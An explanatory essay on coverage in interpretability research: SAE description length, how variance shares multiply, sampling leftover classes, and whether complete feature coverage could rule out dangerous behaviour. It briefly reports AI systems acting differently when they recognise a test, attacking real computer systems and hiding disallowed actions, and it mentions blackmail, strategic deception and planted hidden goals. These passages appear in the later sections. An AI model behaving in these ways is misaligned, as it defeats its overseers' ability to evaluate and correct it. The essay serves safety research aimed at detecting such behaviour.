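Penalizing the number of classes also discourages needless ones. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can represent them with two latents, one for each property, or with three, for A alone, B alone and both together. Minimizing L0 alone favors the three-latent version, because it has one active latent instead of two when both properties occur.

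Three latents give a shorter description than two only if properties A and B often occur together. If A and B are independent, two latents take 0.94 bits per token and three take 0.95. If B occurs on nine tenths of the tokens that have A, three latents take only 0.60. Ayonrinde and colleagues saw a similar effect in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents for almost whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

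### Multiplying shares of variance

One can multiply coverage figures only if each is a share of what the figure before it covers. Suppose an SAE reconstructs 85% of the variance at one layer, labelled latents carry 60% of the reconstructed variance, and latents in named classes carry half of the labelled part. The named classes then account for

0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.255,

or about 25% of the variance. A paper that reported the three figures separately could easily leave readers with a much better impression.

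The result is only approximate because latents are correlated. Let **ℓ** be the labelled latents' contribution to the reconstruction and **u** the contribution of the rest. Then

Var(**x̂**) = Var(**ℓ**) + Var(**u**) + 2 Cov(**ℓ**, **u**).

Suppose the labelled latents' separate share is 45% of the total, the unlabelled latents' is 25%, and the shared term is 30%. The labelled latents then account for 45% if they get none of the shared term, 60% if the two groups split it evenly, and 75% if they get all of it. This choice moves the final answer between 19% and 32%, and dividing the labelled latents into classes raises the same problem. If latents partly cancel, the shared term is negative, and the separate shares can add up to more than 100%.

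The 85% has a related problem, because it is one minus the FVU, not the reconstruction's share of the variance. A reconstruction that points in exactly the right direction but is 10% too short has an FVU of only 1%, yet it has 81% of the activation's variance. The remaining 18 percentage points come from the covariance between the reconstruction and the error.

A simpler method is to rebuild the activation from only the latents in named classes and measure the FVU of the result. This avoids having to decide how to divide the correlations between groups. If the FVU is 0.78, the named classes account for 22% of the variance. One can also splice this partial reconstruction into the model and measure how far its predictions change. For a single prompt, the replacement score of an attribution graph also measures a whole chain at once, but it only separates latents from errors.

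### Reporting what was left over

Most studies could report more about the items their categories leave out with little extra work. If annotators can answer "none of these", researchers can add test sentences known to fit no class and measure how often annotators choose that answer. If annotators choose it for only half of the test sentences, and never for a sentence that does fit a class, then a 5% rate of "none of these" among the original sentences suggests that about 10% of them fit no class.

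People should also read a random sample of the leftover class. The most striking examples may suggest new classes, but they can't show how common anything is. If people read *n* random items and find no instance of some behaviour, that behaviour makes up at most about 3/*n* of the class, with 95% confidence. With 300 items the limit is 1%, which in a class of 20,000 sentences could still mean 200 instances. The limit assumes the readers would recognise the behaviour. People should sample the named classes too, since a threat of blackmail can count as plan generation.

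Another check is to fit a second taxonomy to the remainder, as Koriagin and colleagues did when they trained a small SAE on another SAE's error. Any SAE can recover some of the variance of noise, so the useful measure is how much more it recovers from the real error than from random vectors with the same covariance. For text, one can split the leftover sentences in half, cluster each half separately and see whether the same groups appear.

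Every coverage figure should also name the whole it refers to. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, do this in a study of training data. They use a language model to pick out the latents relevant to a task and define

Feature Activation Coverage = (relevant latents that fire on the dataset) / (relevant latents that fire on a large reference collection).

A dataset that activates 800 of 1,000 dictionary latents has a coverage of 80%. Coverage correlated strongly with performance after training (*r* = 0.95), so it seems useful for choosing data. Li and colleagues call the other 200 latents "missing features", although the dictionary already contains them. A feature without a latent is counted in neither the 800 nor the 1,000, so coverage could reach 100% even if the dictionary lacked most of the model's features.

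Cammarata's estimate for neurons also has a clear denominator, the number of "poles". Each neuron has two, one positive and one negative. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. At that rate, a model with a million neurons would have 40,000 to 80,000 such poles. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

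A taxonomy can also miss weak activations. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports a finding from Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This supports focusing on strong activations for most purposes. But the 2.9% is an average, so weak activations that matter only on a few unusual prompts would hardly affect it.

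### Whether near-complete coverage is a sensible goal

The main argument for seeking complete coverage is that it could let researchers show that a model lacks a particular feature. If they could list all of a model's features and show that none served to deceive users, they could rule out deception even in untested situations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a similar hope for jailbreaks, which developers can currently discover only by trial and error. He argues that looking inside a model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has.

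Even a complete list of features would miss what they do in combination. Someone who checks features one at a time assumes what Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity, which means that the explanation of a group of features is the sum of their separate explanations. This is reasonable for an SAE's decoder, which adds the latents' directions together, but later layers combine features in more complicated ways. For example, features for permissions, past dates and sending email are each harmless, but a model that uses them together may send an email it no longer has permission to send. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so nobody can check every combination by hand.

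The researchers who stopped pursuing completeness mostly argue that it cannot be achieved. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind give several reasons, including superposition, the growing complexity of models that use tools over many steps, and dictionary approximation error that "shows no signs of going away". Networks can also compensate when an experimenter removes a component, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, went further in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the *80,000 Hours* podcast. In a passage quoted in *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, he says he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

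Smith and colleagues also object to measuring progress by coverage. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and lowered the reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but they didn't know what the reduction meant in practice while some error remained. They now recommend judging interpretability by performance on "proxy tasks", concrete tests related to a safety goal.

In standard tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This required only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

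The example is convincing evidence that something was present, but a rate that stayed at 0% would have been much weaker evidence that the model was aligned, because the researchers might have subtracted the wrong direction or only part of the right one.

Lindsey gives somewhat different reasons for the change at Anthropic. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Such an investigation starts from a known event and may succeed even if it uncovers only a small part of the mechanism. Lindsey also wants to use interpretability to catch misbehaviour as it happens and to predict how training will affect alignment, and these aims require more coverage.

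Critics worry that researchers will pursue task results at the expense of understanding. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods have extra costs and must compete with simpler methods that don't look inside the model, so the work that survives will be whatever beats those methods, even if other work taught researchers more. This is a real risk for research on remainders in particular, because a test usually has a known answer, and a method gets no credit for finding things nobody thought to test for. Smith and colleagues accept that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy task. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. They also don't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with time.

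Cammarata is more optimistic about a full account because neurons now look much more understandable. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. If the newer figures hold up, describing most of a model's components may be feasible. Ruling out a dangerous behaviour would still require understanding how neurons combine and how they respond to inputs unlike those researchers used to describe them.

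Some proxy tasks can measure coverage directly. Smith and colleagues mention an experiment in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and another group, who didn't know what it was, tried to find it. Researchers could extend this by planting 20 unusual behaviours. If the auditors found 15 of them, along with six that nobody had planted, their detection rate would be 75%. At the same rate for unplanted behaviours, there would be about eight of those in total. Unlike capture and recapture with two dictionaries, this method starts with a known number of real targets. It would still underestimate the total if planted behaviours were easier to find than unplanted ones, which seems likely because somebody had to think of each planted behaviour.
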